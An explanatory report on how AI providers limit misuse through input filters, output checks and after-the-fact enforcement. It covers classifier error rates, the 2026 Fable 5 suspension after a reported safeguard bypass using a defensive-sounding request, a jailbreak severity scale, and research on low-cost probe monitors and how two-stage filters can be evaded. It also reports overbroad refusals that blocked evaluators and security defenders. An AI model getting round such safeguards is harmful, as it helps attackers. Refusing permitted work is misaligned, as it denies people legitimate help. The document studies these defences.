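# Input filtering, output prevention and after-the-fact enforcement as ways to limit AI misuse

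## What happens when a request reaches an AI system

AI misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm or break the law, for example by writing malware with it or producing sexual images of someone without consent. The term excludes accidents and cases where a system acts against its user's wishes. Companies that run AI systems try to limit misuse with safeguards, which are measures that make misuse less likely, less successful or less harmful. A safeguard can act when a request arrives (input filtering), before a harmful answer or action takes effect (output prevention), or after the answer has gone out (after-the-fact enforcement).

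Many safeguards sit outside the AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A system combines one or more models with other components. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a language model with an interface, content filters, an account database and often a store of past conversations. When a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from one of the other components.

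### The path of one request

Suppose a pharmacology student opens a chatbot, attaches a scientific paper about a toxin and asks how the toxin binds to nerve cells.

The student has signed in, so the account links the question to a person. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of controls that apply while a model is in use, Ansari (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all identify the calling account and can trace its requests, though this falls short of the full know-your-customer checks that financial regulation requires. The account can also affect how strictly the system treats a request. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is adding "a range of account trust signals" to its safeguards and runs programmes that give verified organisations wider access.

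Next the system combines the typed question with the attached paper, earlier turns of the conversation, saved memories and perhaps search results. Microsoft's Foundry service, which hosts OpenAI's models and others, retrieves relevant data from sources the customer has connected and adds it to the prompt before the model processes anything. The models don't store prompts or answers, so the system has to supply whatever the next answer depends on.

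The system then checks the input, usually with a classifier, a model that scores text, images or actions for harm and triggers a response when the score exceeds a set threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's classifiers as smaller automated AI systems. They detect when someone asks Fable 5, a model with advanced abilities in biology and cybersecurity, to do a safeguarded biology task, or when the model is about to give harmful output. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. The student's attached paper could therefore trigger a block even if the typed question would not.

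A blocked request may still get an answer. The system might well pass the student's question to Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic treats toxicology as dual use, meaning that the same knowledge has legitimate and harmful uses. When this switch, called a fallback, happens, the app shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Flagged requests about offensive hacking go to an older model, Opus 4.8, while requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. Customers who reach Fable through the API, the interface by which other software sends requests, have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, blocked requests go unanswered.

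If the question passes, the model generates an answer piece by piece, though it may decline because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests. From outside, this refusal looks much like a block by a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the customer's software receives the code "refusal" in both cases, and only a further field identifies the classifier that fired.

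The output check examines what the model has produced. Microsoft scores both prompts and answers in real time and filters them at configured thresholds. A system can hold an answer back until the check is complete, or check it as it appears on the screen. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes stop a reply midstream, and the customer then pays for the part that had already arrived. For an AI agent, a system that uses tools to run code or send messages, the check comes after an action is proposed and before it is carried out. Ansari describes checks of this kind, some of which require approval for each action.

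A provider cannot take back an answer once it is delivered, but it usually keeps a record. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Approved customers can get zero data retention, under which the provider discards requests and answers once it has processed them. Even then, OpenAI retains an uploaded image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material.

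Providers now differ on how much of this record they need for their strongest models. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, while OpenAI was testing a way to spot patterns of misuse across related interactions without retaining the data. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes a safety signal, sent to the company, that can determine whether enforcement is necessary. It says OpenAI staff cannot access the content, even when the system flags it.

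Later review can look for patterns across requests. Microsoft's abuse monitoring, for example, looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a customer has breached its terms. If it finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers, which AI models review by default and authorised employees review where necessary. Microsoft may then slow or suspend the customer's access. Some customers can apply to turn off human review, though Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate. Monitoring of this kind might flag a customer who asks forty questions over a month, each about a different stage of producing a toxin, even though a single question would be unlikely to attract attention.

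All of this assumes a hosted model, which runs on computers that a provider controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A downloaded copy keeps what it learned in training but comes without the provider's account system, checks, log or reviewers, though the person running it can add their own. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can also undo the safety training, and that the developer can't recall the copies or ensure that anyone installs a fix. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not a determined one who finds another copy. Companies also sell access to open-weight models that they host with their own checks, so the safeguards depend on who controls the computers running the model.

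### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier gives a score on a scale, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. A false positive is a harmless request, answer or account that a safeguard treats as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It catches 95 harmful requests and misses five, but it also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a missed request could do and on what happens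 to the people flagged by mistake. Anthropic calls its safeguards on the Fable models "intentionally broad" and advises against using those models for professional biology research at present. Its justification is that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A fallback somewhat reduces the effect on people flagged by mistake, since the student in the example still gets an answer.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past safeguards, whether the classifier, the model's training or both. It is universal if it works across most harmful requests in a field. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced exercise that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Because attackers deliberately search for a classifier's false negatives, its error rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well it will stop them.

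### Telling the three kinds of safeguard apart

Input filtering determines whether and how the system will respond, based on the request and its context, before the system generates an answer. Output prevention stops harmful content or actions from being produced or taking effect, either by training the model or by checking what it produces. After-the-fact enforcement detects misuse after answers have gone out and acts on the account or person responsible.

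| Safeguard | What evidence exists at the decision? | What does the decision act on? | May harm already have happened? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input filtering | The request, its attached context and what the provider knows of the account | The request: answer it, refuse it or send it to another model | Not from this request |
| Output prevention | For a check, the request plus a full or partial answer or a proposed action; for a trained refusal, the request alone | The content or the action | Not from anything still held back |
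| After-the-fact enforcement | Delivered answers, often from many requests, and sometimes reports from outside | The account or the person | Yes |

The tests sometimes give different results. A model trained to decline uses only the request and its context, as an input filter does. But the request reaches the model, and the training changes the model's output, so a trained refusal counts as output prevention.

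Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes an awkward case in which an input filter keeps blocking a user's requests and the provider then warns, restricts or bans the user. Each block is input filtering, but the ban is enforcement, even though no harmful answer went out, because the provider bases it on a history of attempts and applies it to an account. When the other two tests conflict, the most useful of the three is what the decision acts on.

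When a system blocks a reply partway through, the third test becomes a matter of degree. The block prevents only the rest of the reply, so it comes too late if the dangerous detail has already appeared.

Input filtering, output prevention and after-the-fact enforcement can use the same tools. For example, an operator can use a classifier score to block a request immediately and also log it as evidence for suspending the account later.

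### Training data and "after deployment"

People also use "filtering" for an operation on training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "data filtering" in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) to mean removing content from training datasets so that a model does not acquire certain capabilities. This involves no user or request and produces a different model, so it belongs with output prevention. The two kinds of filtering are easy to confuse because their tools overlap. Clifford reports that OpenAI used classifiers developed for its filters to find material to remove from the training data of DALL-E 3, an image generator. Ready Research's draft *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, which covers far more than misuse, lists filtering under data governance, model safety engineering and content safety controls.

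"After deployment" can also be confused with "after the fact." Deployment means putting a system into operational use, so every safeguard that runs on live traffic works after deployment, including an input check that runs before the model has written anything. "After the fact" means after the system has delivered an answer. Publications use "post-deployment" differently. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts tools that detect harmful outputs under "product deployment" and keeps "post-deployment monitoring" for tools such as watermarks, which help people trace AI-generated content once it is circulating. Ready Research's post-deployment category, by contrast, includes automated misuse detection and the tracking of user interactions.

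### How published lists divide the field

The research organisation GovAI published Clifford's list when GPT-4 was a leading model, and it is now mostly of historical interest. Clifford names six techniques: fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), filters on inputs and outputs, rejection sampling (generating several answers and showing only the one that scores best), system prompts (standing instructions that the user usually does not see), dataset filtering and monitoring-based restrictions. Clifford calls the first five preventative and treats the sixth as a response to misuse or attempted misuse. This division is close to the one between after-the-fact enforcement and everything else, but the list puts input and output filters in a single entry and omits falling back to a weaker model.

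The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards against biological misuse by function: limiting what a model is capable of, shaping its behaviour, detecting and intervening, controlling access, and helping others defend themselves, for example by sharing intelligence with companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. It also sorts them by whether they apply to the model, the system or society. The detection group includes both classifiers that act on a single exchange and monitoring that follows a user over time, so the taxonomy does not show whether a safeguard acts before or after the model's output reaches the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also groups content filters with the monitoring that lets developers cut off malicious users. This grouping is reasonable for an engineer deciding what to build, since both run on the system around the model, but it is less helpful to someone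 asking whether a safeguard can stop a first offence.

Ansari writes with regulators in mind and divides twenty mechanisms into three groups: monitoring produces evidence, verification makes that evidence trustworthy, and enforcement constrains what a system does. Ansari counts output filters, rate limits and access control as enforcement, even though an output filter stops an answer before anyone sees it rather than acting after the fact. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, including output filtering, rely on technology already in commercial use. But across twelve combinations of an adversary's role and skill, Ansari rates output filtering adequate in two, partial in five and inadequate in five.

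## What it means to make AI safer to use

Ansari judged output filtering by how well it holds up against particular adversaries. A company that calls its AI "safer to use" could mean something quite different, for example that its chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers to people in distress. The phrase can refer to at least six goals:

- protecting the user, for instance from bad medical advice or from the exposure of private conversations
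- protecting third parties from the user, such as a woman whose photograph someone wants to turn into a sexual image
- obeying a usage policy, the provider's rules on what customers may do
- reducing real-world harm, counted in deaths, injuries or stolen money, whatever the rules say
- raising an attacker's costs, so that misuse takes more time, money or skill
- being able to identify those responsible, so that the provider or the police can act

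A filter that blocks requests for ransomware serves several of these goals, so people often don't say which one they mean. The differences matter when the goals conflict. Zero data retention protects users, because nobody can leak a conversation that the provider has discarded, but it leaves investigators with less evidence. Identity checks help a provider trace a criminal, but they may also deter a victim of domestic abuse who wants to stay anonymous. A chatbot that refuses every question about overdoses might comply with a strict policy and still leave a parent without help when their child has just swallowed a bottle of pills. Banning attackers makes misuse harder, but some will move to an open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider can see what they do.

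Safeguards can also obstruct the people who check whether a system is safe. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Obeying a usage policy is probably the easiest of the six goals to measure, which makes it a tempting substitute for the others. A provider can count the prohibited requests its system refused, but not the attacks that never happened. If most of the refused requests were for information found in any textbook, the number of refusals is a poor guide to harm.

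### A simple model of expected harm

For the goal of reducing real-world harm, a rough formula helps to show what a safeguard can and can't do:

expected harm = attempts × chance an attempt gets usable help × (chance of harm with that help − chance of harm without it) × severity

The difference in brackets is the uplift, or how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other means available. The formula therefore covers only the harm that the AI system adds. If a would-be poisoner could have found the same instructions just as easily in a library, the uplift and the added harm are both zero, even if the conversation looks alarming.

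Input filtering and output prevention mainly lower the chance that an attempt gets usable help. Falling back to a weaker model works partly by reducing uplift, because the weaker model's answer helps an attacker less. Training that removes knowledge from a model can also reduce uplift, because the model can then give only a fluent answer that doesn't work. After-the-fact enforcement mostly lowers the number of attempts, because bans stop some people from trying again and deter others. Occasionally, when weeks pass between the answer and the planned attack, a report to the police may also prevent the attack. Providers have less control over severity, which depends more on things like software updates, vaccines and hospitals.

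Suppose 1,000 people a year each try once to get a chatbot's help with an extortion attack on a company, and that a successful attack costs the victim $2 million. Every number in the following table is invented.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of usable help | Chance of harm with help − without | Expected added loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguards | 1,000 | 50% | 4% − 1% | $30 million |
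| Filters and output checks | 1,000 | 5% | 4% − 1% | $3 million |
| Enforcement only | 600 | 50% | 4% − 1% | $18 million |
| Filters, output checks and enforcement | 600 | 5% | 4% − 1% | $1.8 million |
| No safeguards, but the same help is freely available elsewhere | 1,000 | 50% | 4% − 4% | $0 |

The zero in the bottom row is correct but can mislead. If five companies offer equally useful help, each can report no uplift because attackers could use the other four. Yet the five together have raised attackers' success rate from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. Comparing one company's model with rival products shows whether withdrawing that model alone would help. Measuring what the whole industry has added requires a comparison with a world that lacks all five.

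A safeguard that stops 95 per cent of attempts may stop far fewer than 95 per cent of attackers, because attackers try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 40 per cent chance of getting help at least once. Banning the account after three failed attempts cuts that to about 14 per cent, provided the person can't open another account. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, and a filter may block the same request every time.

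Multiplying averages across very different people is also risky. An expert may be good at getting past safeguards but gain little from the answer, while a novice may have the most to gain but be the least able to get it. It would be better to calculate the harm separately for each group and add up the results.

The formula also omits people whom the safeguard blocks by mistake. In the example, filters and output checks prevent $27 million in losses. If they also stop security staff from fixing flaws that then lead to $5 million in losses, the net benefit is $22 million. If those flaws lead to $30 million in losses instead, the company's customers and other internet users would be better off without the safeguard.

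### Hard limits and alignment

The formula treats a safeguard as a way to change the odds. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) want something stricter for the most dangerous capabilities. They define capability control as setting and enforcing limits on what a model may do, so that nobody can draw out a forbidden ability in ordinary or adversarial use. They argue that developers should treat this as a separate goal from alignment, which aims to make models follow human intent and values.

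Their main reason is that alignment depends on context. An aligned model might well explain how a poison works to a toxicology class but refuse to explain it to someone who has just threatened a neighbour. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. A hard limit applies whatever the context. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of a ban on detailed practical guidance for making a human pathogen more lethal.

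Developers currently tend to pursue alignment and capability control together, in the training that follows a model's initial training on a very large body of text. Siddiqui and colleagues think this encourages developers to concentrate on training and neglect other places to intervene. They recommend controls on the training data, on the model's parameters or internal states, and on the inputs, outputs and actions of the finished system. These include input filtering and output prevention but not banning users.

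They also conjecture that capability control causes most of the "alignment tax", which includes the performance that models lose through safety training. As evidence, they note that models refuse harmless requests, which looks more like an overactive guardrail than a failure to understand what the user wants. This seems plausible, but as they acknowledge, current training mixes capability control with teaching models what users want so thoroughly that it is hard to tell which is responsible.

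Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish between suppressing a capability and removing it. A model with a suppressed capability still has it but doesn't normally show it, whereas removal leaves nothing to draw out. Training a model to refuse mostly suppresses capabilities, and a classifier outside the model can only suppress them. Developers try to remove capabilities by filtering the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. However, several research teams have found traces of supposedly unlearned knowledge that can re-emerge.

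It is hard to tell from outside whether a capability has been removed from a model or only suppressed. A model that fails a test on dangerous virology might lack the knowledge, or might contain it without revealing it in its answers. Current benchmarks often miss abilities that a jailbreak or some further training would bring out. Siddiqui and colleagues call for evaluations that can certify that a capability is absent, which they regard as an unsolved problem.

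One objection to their proposal is that a fully aligned model would decline to help with serious harm anyway, making separate limits redundant. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that people can manipulate context, so the system needs a backstop for when alignment fails. They add that relying on training alone is likely to reduce performance more than using several kinds of control.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone who believes in perfect alignment would expect the model to see through a false story. A stronger reply is that good values don't enable a model to check whether a user really works in a vaccine laboratory. But a hard limit would then block real vaccine researchers along with impostors. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that the knowledge needed to develop vaccines can also help someone make a pathogen, and that this makes absolute limits hard to define.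 Their case is therefore most convincing for the few capabilities that hardly anyone needs for a good purpose.

Another objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for developers to remove the dangerous parts without damaging the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues respond that making a capability harder to draw out is worthwhile in itself, because most realistic attackers have limited resources. That is a fair answer, but it means that what was meant as an absolute prohibition only makes misuse less likely.

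### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model whose most dangerous capability the company had suppressed but not removed. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards could, in principle, use the same abilities.

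Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, soon reported a way around some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's account of the report, Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied with what Moussouris regards as an ordinary defensive request. The researchers then needed several manual steps to produce scripts for testing the repairs.

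Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass. The test scripts and the exploit code that Anthropic mentions may well be the same thing, since one way to test a fix is to try the original attack.

Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. Jassy spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Amazon would not discuss the conversations.

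Accounts also differ on what happened next. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Cai and Haslett they had spent a frantic 24 hours trying to persuade the company to act voluntarily. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came on 12 June with no earlier sign of concern, and that the Commerce Department then set a 90-minute deadline. Much of this comes from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so it is hard to say how much warning Anthropic had.

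On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report on his letter carried by News Times (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

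When the government included Mythos 5, it also cut off the partners Anthropic had chosen to defend important software. Tom's Hardware, citing a Semafor source, reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion may explain why the government included the model. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

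Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to watch for and address security risks, work on standards for later models and tell the government about any malicious use it found. DW adds that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. This is a much narrower meaning of the word than Siddiqui and colleagues', which is about following human values.

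### What the new classifier changed

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99 per cent figure applies only to that technique, not to Fable 5's resistance to jailbreaks in general. Anthropic didn't publish how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, so it is hard to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

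The classifier certainly made Fable 5 better at blocking what its owner wanted to block, but its effect on real-world harm is more doubtful. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, Fable 5 offered almost no help that other models didn't, so making that help harder to get from Fable 5 can have prevented very little harm of the kind in the report.

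Complaints from defenders and other users show that the new safeguards hindered legitimate work, but not by how much. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the safeguards interrupt everyday security work and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout* mentions users who found coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked, although Anthropic later loosened its biology classifier.

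The suspension did more to reduce misuse of the two models than any classifier could, because nobody outside Anthropic could use them. But it also stopped all legitimate use, and attackers could turn to other models. Moussouris argues that they did, but gives no figures. Whether the suspension reduced harm overall depends on how much more dangerous a partly bypassed Fable 5 was than the alternatives, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

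### Does every bypass count as a failure?

Sacks argued that a bypass which lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that this jailbreak was narrow and gave "no Mythos-specific uplift". It wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. The company said it had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

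Dozens of security specialists took Anthropic's side in an open letter, reported in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, which argued that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the results. They also pointed out that the government had not restricted OpenAI's Daybreak, which has similar abilities. Their experience with these models gives their view some weight, but Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's report.

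The government has a reasonable argument, though officials have published little evidence for it. A bypass that produces something harmless still shows that the safeguard can fail. Because Fable 5 keeps the abilities of Mythos 5, officials might reasonably worry about what else the same technique would bring out. The fact that weaker models can find the same easy flaws doesn't settle the matter. A better test would check whether the technique gets Fable 5 to find flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes compare models on the flaws in Amazon's report.

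A rule that treats every bypass as grounds for a recall is still hard to defend. Researchers from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both versions extraordinarily strong. If these safeguards fall short, those of other leading models probably would too.

Amazon's public position is also closer to Anthropic's than its part in the affair might suggest. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog writes that the main purpose of the guardrails is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She approves of the improved Fable 5 because it doesn't give adversaries significant new capabilities. Her test is one of uplift, and a model could pass it while still having minor jailbreaks.

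### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four factors, which Anthropic defines roughly as follows.

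| Factor | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain, or uplift | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public |

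The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The model would have done the same thing in both cases, but attackers would have gained much more from it in 2021.

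The jailbreak in Amazon's report would also score zero, based on Anthropic's evidence. The scale therefore reflects Anthropic's position in its argument with Sacks, that a bypass without uplift is not a serious failure. The scale is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. It works less well as a measure of how much danger AI has created, because the score falls whenever another company releases a model with the same ability, even if attackers are better off than before. A government concerned with the total danger would also need to compare what attackers can do now with what they could do before any of these models existed.

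## Input filtering: deciding from the request

Anthropic's Fable models rely heavily on input filters, and the company has published enough to show how the filters work and what drawbacks they have.

### How a filter reaches a decision

An input filter has to read the whole conversation, not just the latest message, because a request like "now do the same for the second one" means nothing on its own. A flagged request can therefore trigger the filter again later. Anthropic warns that this may happen when users return to Fable after a switch to a weaker model, because the original request is still in the conversation. Editing the earlier message often helps.

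The filter turns this material into a score. Some filters are separate language models that developers train on examples labelled harmful or harmless. Another kind, the activation probe, is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. As a language model processes a prompt, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score:

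score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the w and b that best separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

To set the threshold, developers run the filter on known harmful and harmless requests and work out what share of each group it would flag at each possible threshold. The operator then picks a threshold based on how much harmless traffic it can tolerate flagging, which for a large service is usually very little. Such a service might choose a filter that catches 80 per cent of harmful requests and flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones over one that catches 99 per cent but flags 10 per cent.

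### Predicting an answer that does not exist

The main advantage of deciding early is that a blocked request produces no harmful content. The operator has nothing to delete or cut off halfway, and doesn't pay for an answer it would throw away. Deciding early also lets the operator choose which model should respond.

The disadvantage is that the harm is usually in the answer, which the filter has to predict. Suppose someone pastes an error message and asks how to fix the program. The answer could be a harmless correction or the last fix a piece of malware needed to run. The filter can just as easily block a harmless request. A question about poisoning a reservoir looks alarming, but the model might only have explained why water treatment makes this difficult.

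The right prediction also depends on the model, since a request that gets a useless answer from a weak model may get a dangerous one from a strong model, so developers have to reconsider their filters with each release. Anthropic says in the system card for Fable 5.1, its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, that it chose to block a wider range of borderline cybersecurity requests because the model had become better at hacking.

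A filter has more evidence on long tasks, because it can judge each new step of an AI agent's work in light of the earlier ones, including what the model has already written. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test on ExploitBench, which asks models to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The detection rate is impressive, but nobody in the test was trying to evade the safeguards, and 27 turns is a lot of work to allow before stepping in. Those turns may have contained little of value to an attacker, because Anthropic says in its launch announcement that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the hacking tests it reports there.

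### Cheap monitors that read only the prompt

Checking every prompt with a second language model is expensive. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, adds about 25 per cent to the cost of running the model. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper method. The guarded model has to process the prompt anyway, so they reused its computation for the safety check. They started from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check both prompts and answers, but studied only monitors that see the prompt.

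Researchers tried linear probes on the model's activations. They also tried retraining the model's last layer or last few layers as a classifier that shares the rest of the model's computation. For comparison, they trained four smaller standalone models to do the same job.

The training data consisted of about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half tried to obtain information about building biological weapons, and many of these were disguised. The harmful part of the test set included about 4,000 disguised questions, some using disguises that were not in the training data. Another 2,500 prompts came from people who had tried to break an earlier system. The researchers chose prompts whose answers a classifier had labelled harmful, so doing well on them meant predicting that label from the prompt alone.

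Cunningham and colleagues measured how many harmful prompts each monitor caught at false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent. They put these rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1 to 1 per cent counted as much as the range from 1 to 10 per cent.

The probes differed mainly in how they combined information from different parts of a prompt. One averaged the activations across all tokens. This works badly for long prompts, because 20 dangerous tokens in a 10,000-token document get only 0.2 per cent of the weight. Another probe scored every token and kept a moving average, giving half the weight to the newest score and half to the previous average. If four tokens in a row score 1 after a long run of zeros, the moving average rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and then about 0.94. The probe's output was the highest value the moving average reached, so harmless text before or after a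 dangerous passage couldn't hide it. A third probe added a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether the text was harmful, and read the activations there.

| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection of harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest standalone classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between standalone classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
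| Probe after an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than a standalone classifier costing 25% |

The compute estimates are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of the model's design secret. Retraining more than one layer brought no clear improvement. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the retrained layer did well because it drew on a larger model, which helped it handle unfamiliar prompts.

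They also tested a two-stage filter, in which a cheap monitor clears most prompts and passes the rest to an expensive classifier. The cost for harmless traffic is:

total cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

If the first stage uses 0.1 per cent as much compute as the guarded model, the second uses as much as the guarded model, and 5 per cent of harmless prompts go to the second stage, then filtering harmless prompts takes 5.1 per cent of the guarded model's compute. In the study, the best two-stage filters used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on everything, with no significant loss of performance. Some did slightly better than that classifier alone, because the two stages made different mistakes and the first sometimes cleared harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

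These results show that low-compute monitors can work well on a fixed set of prompts, but not how well they would work against someone trying to evade them. The human attackers had been targeting other models and knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a two-stage filter may create a new weakness, since a request that fools the first monitor never reaches the better one.

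Anthropic nevertheless adopted a similar design for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to the system card, a probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a trained language model. The decision to block uses both results, one of the improvements Cunningham and colleagues suggested.

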